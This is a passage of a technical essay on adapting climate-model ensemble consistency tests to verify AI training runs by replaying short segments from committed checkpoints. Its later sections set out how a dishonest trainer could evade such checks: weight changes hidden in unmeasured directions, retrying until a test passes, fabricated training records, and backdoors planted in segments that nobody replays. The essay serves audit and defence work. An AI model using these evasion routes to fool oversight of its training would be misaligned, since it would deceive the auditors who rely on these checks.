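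The verifier can perturb the last digits of the starting weights, as climate modellers perturb starting temperatures. The verifier can also change the order of the sums by splitting each batch differently or using a different number of GPUs. It makes sense to include more than one type of GPU, because the trouble with fused multiply-add showed that perturbing starting values doesn't always reproduce the effect of changing hardware. Results may also vary more on some types of GPU than on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a language model's probability for its most likely next word varied slightly more between setups on NVIDIA's A100 than on its L40S.

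At the end of each replay, the verifier calculates about a hundred summary quantities. These include the loss (the model's prediction error), the gradient norms (the overall size of the gradient in each part of the network), and the model's scores for chosen words on a few fixed inputs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about a billion weights, divided into 99 blocks called tensors. For these models, one gradient norm per tensor, plus the loss and a few scores, would give slightly more than 100 numbers, close to the 108 variables in the ultra-fast climate test.

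The verifier should calculate all these quantities from the weights saved at the end of the segment, using one fixed batch of data. They can then calculate the same quantities from the trainer's claimed endpoint, without relying on the trainer's logs.

Gradient norms measure size but not direction, so two different gradients can have the same norm. Scores on fixed inputs partly make up for this. The verifier could also multiply each tensor's weights by a fixed random pattern of plus and minus signs and add up the results, which gives a number that depends on direction.

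After that, the calculation is the same as for a climate model, with the replays as the reference ensemble and the trainer's endpoint as the new run.

| Ultra-fast climate test | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|
| Starting state of the atmosphere | Checkpoint with weights and optimiser state |
| Perturbed temperatures | Perturbed weights, reordered sums, several GPU types |
| 9 time steps | Perhaps 10 to 100 optimiser steps |
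| Global means of 108 variables | Loss, gradient norms and scores on fixed inputs |
| 350 accepted runs | 350 replays |
| Three runs on the new machine | One endpoint supplied by the trainer |
| One ensemble for all ports of a model version | Possibly a new ensemble for every segment |

The last two rows are where the analogy is weakest.

### A close relative for finding bugs

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) already uses perturbed runs to set tolerances, though to detect programming errors rather than false claims. Large models train on many GPUs at once, and the code that divides the work can contain bugs that give wrong gradients without crashing the program. *TTrace* compares this code with a simpler program that runs on one GPU.

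They run the simple program once normally and once with its inputs perturbed by about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding alone should change each layer's outputs and gradients. They then run the distributed program for one step from the same weights and data, and flag any tensor that differs from the simple program's by more than that amount. To locate the bug, they give each part of the distributed program the same inputs as the matching part of the simple program, so that an error in one layer can't spread to the next.

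In one of their examples, a bug took 4,000 steps to change the loss by 3%. Finding it from the loss required 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, while their method took 54 seconds. The bugs they plotted caused differences around 100 times the relative rounding error of the number format, whereas rounding differences between correct programs were about the size of that error. In all, the method detected 11 known bugs and three new ones.

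This is good evidence that a short run can reveal a change in the computation that doesn't show up in the loss. But the method bases its allowance for rounding differences on a single perturbed run, and it checks each tensor separately. An ensemble would show how much those differences vary and which of them normally occur together.

The bug in that example affected only the layer that converts words into numbers. Its effect was large in the first few layers and then faded because the later layers, which were correct, absorbed the error. A verifier who recorded only the model's final outputs could miss such a bug, so the summary quantities should cover every layer.

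### How quickly do honest runs drift apart?

The test also depends on how much training amplifies small differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight in an image classifier by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 10 percentage points. Both ended at about 90% accuracy, but this change produced nearly as much variation between finished models as all other sources of randomness combined. They found the same in a small language model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) replicated the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. The resulting networks disagreed on 5.14% of test examples, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from entirely different seeds.

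Chang and colleagues recently took measurements on larger language models, starting three runs from identical weights with the same seed, code and settings. Two ran on one machine and the third on another with the same type of GPU. They perturbed nothing deliberately, but the runs still differed after the first step.

| Training step | Distance between runs with the same seed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025% of the size of the weights |
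| 100 | About 2% of the size of the weights |
| 2,500 | 86% of the distance between runs with different seeds |
| 69,369 (end of training) | 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds |

The last two rows compare a complete repeat run with the original, which other researchers had trained on different hardware. In the first 100 steps, the distance grew about 7,600-fold. At step 100, the runs on separate machines were only 2% to 7% further apart than the two on one machine.

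The finished models also behaved differently. Chang and colleagues gave each model the same safety training, then recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into answering harmful requests, got past its refusals. The correlation between these records was 0.985 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.844 for repeats with the same seed, and 0.814 for runs with different seeds. An honest repeat of the whole run therefore changes a model's pattern of weaknesses nearly as much as changing the seed does.

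A fixed tolerance can fail badly in these conditions. Chang and colleagues predicted that their repeat of a smaller model, with 150 million weights, would match the original's prediction error to within 1% on each of 11 held-out sets of text, but the largest difference was 4.7%. They trained another copy to find out why, and at some steps their two copies differed from each other by up to 15.6%. The 1% limit had been too strict for that stage of training.

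#### After the first steps

These runs all began with random weights, while a verifier will usually start from a partly trained model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers deterministically and perturbed each run once, at different points in training. To judge whether the perturbed run had ended somewhere new, they checked whether the loss rose along a straight line between its final weights and those of the unperturbed run. Changing one weight at the start was enough to cause a rise. Perturbations made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large ones mattered.

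Summers and Dinneen had found a more gradual change. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, the final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on for the rest of training and measured accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed training once. Rounding on a GPU is more like the continuing randomness because it happens at every step, although its errors are tiny.

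Repeated runs can diverge less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Chang and colleagues trained one pretrained model twice to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using identical settings. The two versions ended 6.4 apart, compared with 34.3 for models that saw the examples in a different order. In the last part of this training alone, however, repeats ended 1.67 apart and models with different orders only about 3.05 apart. Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning, so a verifier can't assume that fine-tuning from a later checkpoint is always more stable.

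A verifier most needs to know how far replays drift over the first hundred steps from a checkpoint in the middle of pretraining. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Kwok and colleagues report this measurement for a language model.

### How long should a segment be?

The test can still work when replays drift apart. While the differences are small, training should amplify the effect of a changed computation along with the rounding errors, so a change that stands out after 10 steps may still stand out after 50. But once honest replays are so far apart that they can't drift much further, a dishonest endpoint looks no more distant than an honest one. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments with one image classifier, large and small perturbations led to nearly the same curve of distance over time.

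By this reasoning, a 2,500-step segment would be much too long at the start of pretraining. A hundred steps might work, since the runs were only 2% apart at that point, but nobody has shown that it does.

A segment can also be too short for some quantities to begin to vary. Their standard deviation is then zero, and any difference looks impossible. After one step in Chang and colleagues' runs, three to six of the 99 tensors still agreed exactly. Training programs often print only a few digits of the loss, which can hide early variation. In the same experiment, the printed loss first differed between step 7 and step 26, so the verifier should store the loss at full precision.

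The normality check that sets the length of a climate run would also help a verifier choose the length of a training segment. Price-Broncucia and colleagues ran MPAS-A for one simulated day before perturbing it, so that they began from a realistic state, because its developers said some cloud and rain variables needed time to settle. For similar reasons, a verifier should choose the segment length using a partly trained model instead of random weights.

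The verifier can only compare endpoints that the trainer saved. OPEN-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, but a trainer who saved one every 2,500 steps would leave no short segments to check. The parties would have to agree on extra checkpoints before training starts.

A verifier could instead test long runs and compare only quantities that stay stable, as the one-year climate test does. The loss may be one such quantity. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the loss of two repeat runs after step 10,000 stayed within 0.011 of the average of three original runs, even though the weights were far apart. But the loss alone can't replace the hundred or so variables in the climate test, and full repeats take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a project that needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for each model with 7 billion weights. An ensemble of 350 such models would take more than 5 million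 GPU-hours.

### One endpoint instead of three

The trainer supplies only one endpoint, so the verifier can't require the same components to fail in two runs out of three. Without that safeguard, about 40% of honest trainers would fail a test with 50 components and the usual limit of two standard deviations. Lowering that rate to 0.5% would take a limit of about 2.7 standard deviations, according to the binomial formula used for the climate test. The wider limit makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a changed computation shifts five components by three standard deviations each and doesn't affect the other 45.

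| Endpoints | Condition for failure | Honest trainer fails | Changed computation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 components beyond 2 standard deviations in at least 2 runs | 0.35% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 3 components beyond 2 standard deviations | 40% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 3 components beyond 2.7 standard deviations | 0.5% | 77% |
| 1 | Sum of squared scores above 79.5 | 0.5% | 82% |

The last row uses a different rule, in which the verifier divides each score by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up all 50. For an honest endpoint, the total averages 50 and exceeds 79.5 only 0.5% of the time. Because the total depends on how far out each score is, a single component nine standard deviations out would be enough for a failure, which it would not be under the climate rule.

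These figures assume that each component follows a bell curve and that its variance is accurately known. The bell-curve assumption is harder to check at 2.7 standard deviations than at 2, because only two or three of 350 replays should fall that far out on any given component.

The verifier also can't respond to a failure with three new runs, as a climate modeller can. More replays only improve the estimate of the normal range, so a trainer's endpoint that fell outside that range by chance will still fail. The trainer could repeat the segment on the original hardware, if it still exists in the same configuration.

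Testing three segments instead of one would restore some of the lost protection. If the trainer used the wrong learning rate throughout, all three endpoints should deviate in similar ways, and the verifier could again require the same components to fail at least twice. The verifier would need to use one set of loadings for all three segments so that each component means the same thing in every segment. The test would miss a change the trainer made in only one segment.

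### A new ensemble for every segment?

NCAR can reuse one ensemble for every port of a model version because all the runs begin from the same simulated weather. In an audit, each segment of the training run begins with different weights, uses different data and may have a different learning rate, so an ensemble for steps 40,000 to 40,100 would be of little use for checking steps 60,000 to 60,100.

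If every segment needs its own ensemble, checking one segment with 350 replays of 100 steps each takes 35,000 steps. Chang and colleagues' models took 69,369 steps to train, so checking two segments would take about as much computing as training the whole model. The replays can run at the same time, but that doesn't reduce the total computing.

Shortening the segments is the simplest way to reduce computation. With 10 steps per segment instead of 100, the ensemble needs 3,500 steps in total. Recording fewer quantities also reduces the number of runs needed (MPAS-A, with 43 variables, needed only 200), but it makes the verifier more likely to miss a change that affects only a few quantities.

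A larger saving might come from separating the centre of the ensemble from its spread. The centre changes with every segment, but the standard deviations and the correlations between quantities may change more slowly. The verifier could estimate these from full ensembles at a few checkpoints and make only ten replays for each segment in between, to locate the centre. That would take 1,000 steps per segment instead of 35,000. An average of ten replays isn't exact, so the limit would have to widen by a factor of

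$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 1.05,$$

from 2.7 to about 2.83 standard deviations. This is a small price if the spread really is similar from one checkpoint to the next. It may not be, because a higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step and could make replays separate faster. The verifier would have to compare full ensembles from several stages of training before relying on the shortcut.

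### When low precision erases the perturbation

Most large AI models do much of their arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. A common one, BF16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so rounding can erase a tiny perturbation. The attempt to test MPAS-A in single precision failed for this reason.

Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and round it to BF16 for the multiplications. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, while neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart, or 65,536 times as far. If the verifier changes the last digit of a weight in the 32-bit copy, its BF16 value changes only when the weight is next to a rounding boundary, which is about one time in 65,536. Perturbing a single weight would therefore almost never affect the first multiplication. Perturbing every weight in a billion-weight model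 would make about 15,000 of them round differently, which is probably enough to separate the runs.

Even then, some perturbations may vanish inside the network. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that in trained language models, small perturbations in the early layers either grow rapidly or disappear. Below a threshold that depends on the input, the output stays exactly the same. This is less likely in training, because each step combines gradients from many inputs and the perturbation only has to survive on one of them. The verifier should still check for identical replays, since 350 replays with only 50 distinct results contain far less information than 350 distinct ones.

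Jiang and colleagues choose perturbations to match the number format. For BF16 training, they change the inputs by about one BF16 rounding error. They use a change of the same size for training with 8-bit multiplications, because the programs they tested add up the products and store the results in higher precision. In both cases, the resulting differences grew gradually from layer to layer.

A perturbation of this size is large for climate modelling, but no larger than the errors BF16 arithmetic already introduces. The reference replays and the trainer's run should use the same declared format. If a trainer declares BF16 but used an 8-bit format, the computation has changed and the run should fail the test.

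### Qualifying hardware before an audit

The method looks most promising for deciding, before any audit, whether a new type of GPU or a new kernel library (a collection of GPU routines for operations such as matrix multiplication) trains models in the same way as an accepted setup. Climate modellers do something similar when they port a model.

The tester can use the same few standard checkpoints for every test, and so has to build each ensemble only once. With 10-step segments, an ensemble of 350 replays takes 3,500 steps, and testing each new GPU type then takes only three 10-step runs. If the result is borderline, the tester can make 30 more runs.

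*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a case where an ensemble test would have helped. The developers of numbat, a new training library, used it to train GPT-2 and compared the results with those of llm.c, an established program. They first gave both programs the same weights and data. After ten optimiser steps, the losses differed by 0.00013, well within llm.c's fixed tolerance of 0.01. In the longer training run that followed, numbat's loss on held-out text was lower than llm.c's at all eight points of comparison, by 0.061 on average. The developers ran llm.c again on another machine to see how much its results varied. At step 2,000, the losses of the two llm.c runs differed by only 0.0035.

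The developers think numbat's loss was lower mainly because it processed 0.195% more data per step. This can't explain much of the gap. By step 750, the extra data amounted to about one and a half steps, and the loss was falling by less than 0.003 per step, so the extra data accounts for about 0.004 of the 0.108 gap at that step. The real cause may be harmless, such as different random starting weights. An ensemble of ten-step llm.c runs would have shown whether a difference of 0.00013 was normal, and a few long llm.c runs with different starting weights would have shown whether 0.061 was.

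Chang and colleagues used a simple check of this kind when they wanted to divide part of their fine-tuning among GPUs in a new way. They trained one model twice with the old arrangement and measured the distance between the results, which was 6.4. They had decided in advance that a run with the new arrangement could end at most 1.25 times as far away. But one repeat is too few to show how much runs normally differ. When they later compared 12 models trained both ways, the pairs were 8.97 apart on average, or 1.4 times the original distance. The new arrangement may have caused the increase, or the first pair may have been unusually close. On the jailbreak prompts, the paired models behaved almost identically, with a correlation of 0.9999 after correction for sampling noise.

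If two types of GPU pass such a test against each other, a verifier can reasonably replay on one what the trainer ran on the other. If they fail, the verifier needs reference runs on the trainer's type of GPU. The result may not carry over to another model size or number format, because GPU libraries often choose different routines for different matrix shapes and formats. Jiang and colleagues found their three new bugs by trying many combinations of ways to divide work among GPUs, and one appeared only when two of those ways were combined.

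## Would the test hold against a trainer who wants to pass it?

Climate modellers designed the ensemble consistency test to find accidents, such as a compiler fault or an off-by-one error, that cooperative developers would want to know about. Everyone involved in qualifying a new type of GPU also wants to know the true answer. But in an audit, a dishonest trainer wants to pass whatever the truth is, and may know exactly how the test works.

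Price-Broncucia and colleagues claim only that it appears very difficult to make a "non-contrived" change to the atmosphere model that leaves the global averages unchanged. A dishonest trainer's change would be contrived, so the detection rates from climate trials don't apply to it. In the closest thing to an attack in those trials, Milroy and colleagues designed two changes to pass the test after nine time steps, and both did.

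### Changes that leave the averages alone

MPAS-A divides the globe into 40,962 cells with up to 55 levels, so a three-dimensional field can contain about 2.25 million values. The test replaces each field with its average, which leaves 43 numbers for the whole atmosphere. If someone warmed half of the atmosphere by one degree and cooled the other half by one degree, the average temperature would stay the same. If the other 42 averages also stayed the same, the scores would not change.

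Fixing the average of $n$ values leaves $n-1$ independent ways to change them, which is more than two million for one full field in MPAS-A. The test then keeps only 26 principal components of the 43 averages, so the averages can also move in 17 independent directions without affecting any score.

Accidents rarely stay within these unseen directions, because temperature, wind and cloud all affect one another. A climate developer also can't set the output directly, only change the code that produces it. A trainer, however, can put any numbers in the file of weights they hand over. If the model has a billion weights and the verifier calculates 100 summary quantities, those quantities restrict small changes to the weights in at most 100 of the billion directions.

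This doesn't prove that a useful attack exists, since a change also has to do what the trainer wants without ruining the model. Liu and Sharma looked for such an attack on their own method, which records a projection of the weights (a fixed set of weighted sums) at every update. The projection is public, so they tried to change how a model with 100 million weights behaved on chosen text while preserving both the projection and the model's normal behaviour. The check detected every attempt they plot.

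That is encouraging, but their check can require projections to match to about one part in 100,000 because it compares a set of weights with a record of the same weights. An ensemble test has to accept the differences between honest replays, which in Chang and colleagues' runs reached about 2% of the size of the weights after 100 steps. Attempts that fail against the strict check might well succeed against a looser ensemble test.

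### Why a pass is not evidence of sameness

The ensemble test assumes that the two versions behave identically unless the data contradict this, so a pass may mean only that there was too little data to tell them apart. Climate modellers can accept this because they have other reasons to trust a port, but a verifier who doesn't trust the trainer has none.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the versions differ by at least some margin. It passes the new version only if the data show the difference is smaller. Too little data then leads to a failure instead of a pass.

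Suppose a single quantity has a standard deviation of 1 across honest runs, the verifier knows its honest average exactly, and a difference of 1 from that average would matter. The ordinary test fails 5% of honest versions. The equivalence test passes a version only if the average of its new runs is within 1 of the honest average, with at least 1.645 standard errors to spare on both sides, so a version that is off by 1 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

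| New runs | Ordinary test passes a version that is off by 1 | Equivalence test passes a version that is off by 1 | Equivalence test passes an honest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 2% | 7% |
| 12 | 7% | 5% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 5% | 99.99% |

With three runs, the ordinary test passes most altered versions and the equivalence test rejects most honest ones. The verifier learns little from either result, but the equivalence test doesn't let a dishonest trainer benefit from the shortage of data.

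Because a trainer supplies a single endpoint, an equivalence test would need a margin of about 3.6 standard deviations to give an honest endpoint a 95% chance of passing. If the endpoint passed, the verifier could conclude only that the computation had probably not shifted the measured quantity by more than that margin. Testing several segments would allow a tighter margin, but only for a change that affected all of them in the same way.

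Someone also has to choose the margin for an equivalence test. Climate modellers avoided this choice because nobody could define a "climate-changing" difference, and it's no easier to say how large a change in a gradient norm would matter. An equivalence test also misses changes in the same directions as the ordinary test, because it can only show that the quantities it measures are close.

### Trying until something passes

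On the Derecho supercomputer, MPAS-A with fused multiply-add failed 88.37% of its three-run tests. A developer who made three runs and reported the result honestly would probably see the failure. But if someone makes a fresh set of three runs whenever a test fails, and reports only a pass, the chance of getting at least one pass in 20 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.8837^{20} \approx 92\%.$$

Choosing among existing runs takes even less work. Of the 4,060 possible sets of three from Price-Broncucia and colleagues' runs on Derecho, about 472 pass, and anyone who could choose which runs to submit would need only one passing set. A more sensitive test makes a passing set slower to find but doesn't prevent someone from finding one. If each try had a 99% chance of failing, 100 tries would still produce at least one pass 63% of the time.

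The usual remedy is to make the trainer commit to a run before learning how the verifier will check it. The trainer publishes a hash of the saved files, which reveals nothing useful about their contents but lets the verifier detect any later substitution. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), for example, requires the trainer to post hashes of the weights before verification begins.

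In *SciCheck*, the trainer commits to the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and the verifier then draws segments at random to replay. If the verifier reveals the draws after each pass, a trainer who has seen all of them knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can safely invent it. The verifier therefore has to keep the draws secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run.

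*SciCheck* also proposes a public ledger that keeps every posted attempt with its verdict, so that nobody can quietly discard a failure. But before posting anything, a trainer who knows the test could privately repeat a 100-step segment as often as they like, build their own reference ensemble and commit only to an endpoint that passes. A commitment prevents this only if the trainer can't work out the verdict in advance.

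The rules should also fix the number of retries beforehand. Allowing one retry would reduce an honest trainer's risk of failing from 0.5% to 0.0025%, if the two results were independent. It would also raise the chance of passing from about 12% to 22% for a computation with an 88% failure rate on a single test.

### Choosing the questions afterwards

A verifier can keep the verdict unpredictable by choosing the summary quantities after the trainer commits. For example, it can wait until then to draw the random plus and minus signs for the sums of weights, so that the trainer doesn't know in advance which sums to preserve.

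These sums are less sensitive than well-chosen ones, though. Suppose that honest replays typically end a distance $e$ from their average, that the rounding noise is spread evenly over many weights, and that a trainer's change moves the endpoint by a distance $d$ unrelated to that noise. Each random sum, squared, is then on average larger than for an honest endpoint by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{d^2}{e^2}.$$

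With 100 random sums and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the verifier would detect a change as large as the noise about 99% of the time, but one 30% as large only about 3% of the time. Random sums in effect measure distance, which is a poor way to detect a small systematic change among much larger random ones. It makes sense to use them alongside the fixed quantities, which can be far more sensitive to ordinary errors.

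The verifier could also choose the test inputs afterwards. This would reveal a change that affects the model's behaviour broadly, but probably not a backdoor. If one input in 10,000 triggers the hidden behaviour, 100 random inputs have only about a 1% chance of including such an input.

Dalmasso and colleagues proposed machine-learning classifiers for climate models, which can look for differences that nobody thought to capture in a summary statistic. In an audit, the classifier would have hundreds of replays to learn from but only one endpoint from the trainer. A dishonest trainer could also train a similar classifier and adjust the endpoint's weights until that classifier found nothing unusual.

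### Redoing the work

None of these measurements proves that the trainer did any training. *SciCheck* tested this with fabricated runs, in which a forger trained for part of the time and then filled in the rest of the record with real statistics from earlier in the run, plus a little noise. Three statistical detectors rated a fabricated record as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

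The only check in that study that caught these forgeries was replaying segments from committed checkpoints. If a share $s$ of the segments is fake and the verifier replays $k$ of them at random, the forgery escapes with a probability of at most about

$$(1-s)^k.$$

If the verifier replays ten segments, the chance of missing the forgery is 35% when a tenth of the run is fake and 3% when three-tenths of it is. The measured rates were 31–49% and 2–4%, depending on the type of network. To catch 95% of forgeries in which a tenth of the run is fake, the verifier would have to replay 29 segments.

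Random replay is much less likely to catch a trainer who tampers with only one segment, for example to plant a backdoor. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the chance of drawing that segment would be only 1.5–12%. The ensemble test has the same weakness, since even a perfect test of one segment can't detect tampering in the others. The verifier should also check that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends at the submitted model. Otherwise, a trainer could commit to an honest run and then submit a different model.

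Replay also needs a limit on how far the verifier's result may be from the trainer's. *SciCheck* sets the limit at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own replays. For one image classifier, the limit ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. One forged run passed with an error of 58% against a limit of 65%, because the trainer had really computed 35 of the 50 steps in the segment that the verifier drew.

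An ensemble test might be most useful here as a better way to set the limit. It would measure how much each of many quantities varies between honest replays, instead of allowing a large margin on a single distance. Nobody has tried this against a deliberate forger. *SciCheck*'s results also come from networks with at most 500,000 weights, and its forgers did not adapt their methods to the replay check.

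#### Checking smaller pieces

Checking individual operations leaves less room for a hidden change. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this for finished models. The provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation. The verifier then picks a random path from an output back to the input and checks each value on the path against the values that feed into it.

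Yao and colleagues studied how well their limits for individual operations withstand deliberate evasion. Their simulated attackers knew the limits and tried to change a model's answer without exceeding them. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when these were three times as loose as the measurements. Against the looser limits from rounding theory, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, and none on the two smaller models. (Worst-case limits, which don't assume that rounding errors are independent, let through far more attacks on two of the three models.)

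This is the best evidence so far that limits based on honest variation can withstand an informed attacker. But each attack had to change one answer from a finished model. Yao and colleagues found that small deviations within the limits did not naturally add up from one operation to the next, but they did not test whether deviations could add up over thousands of training steps.

Exact reproduction prevents a trainer from disguising a change as rounding error, but it can't reveal tampering in steps that nobody replays. Liu and Sharma replay about 1% of updates. Their check would therefore miss a single bad update about 99% of the time, but if there were 300 bad updates, it would miss all of them only about 5% of the time.

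Even a perfect replay shows only that the trainer followed the declared procedure. If the declared data contain a backdoor, the replay will reproduce it.

### What should follow a failure?

A failure shows that the trainer's result is unusual compared with the reference runs. The cause could be tampering, but it could also be chance, an undeclared library version, a mistake in the trainer's records or a bug in the verifier's own software.

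Among trainers who fail the test, honest ones can easily outnumber cheaters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 audited trainers cheated, and that the test catches 80% of cheaters and fails 0.5% of honest trainers. It will fail 80 cheaters and about 50 honest trainers, so 38% of the failures will be false alarms. Now suppose that 2% of the honest trainers used hardware whose arithmetic the ensemble doesn't cover, and that they fail 88% of the time, as MPAS-A did with fused multiply-add. About 223 honest trainers would then fail, making up 74% of all failures.

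The verifier's own reference runs can also cause false alarms. *SciCheck*'s replay check rejected three honest runs of a mid-sized image classifier. When the researchers trained a new reference run for the verifier and repeated the experiment, the check rejected none. The trainers' runs had the same random seeds in both experiments, so the false alarms probably came from an unusual reference run.

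After a failure, the verifier should first rule out ordinary causes. Running more replays would show whether the limits were too narrow, and testing other committed segments would show whether the discrepancy recurs. The verifier should also confirm the number format, software versions and GPU type, then build a reference ensemble on the same configuration. If the trainer still has the original machines, repeating the segment on them under observation would help distinguish a hardware effect from a false record.

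If the discrepancy remains, the parties can look for the earliest step at which their results differ by more than rounding explains, and then for the operation responsible, so that the trainer has something specific to explain. A difference that begins when the program loads a batch of data suggests that the data were not what the trainer declared, while one that begins in a matrix multiplication could come from a different GPU routine. Neither finding shows intent, because a faulty data loader can produce the same evidence as a deliberate substitution.

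If a new device caused the failure, the verifier can update the limits, as Yao and colleagues recommend, but should first measure the device independently. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could blame every failure on unfamiliar hardware, and each excuse the verifier accepted would widen the limits for the next attempt.
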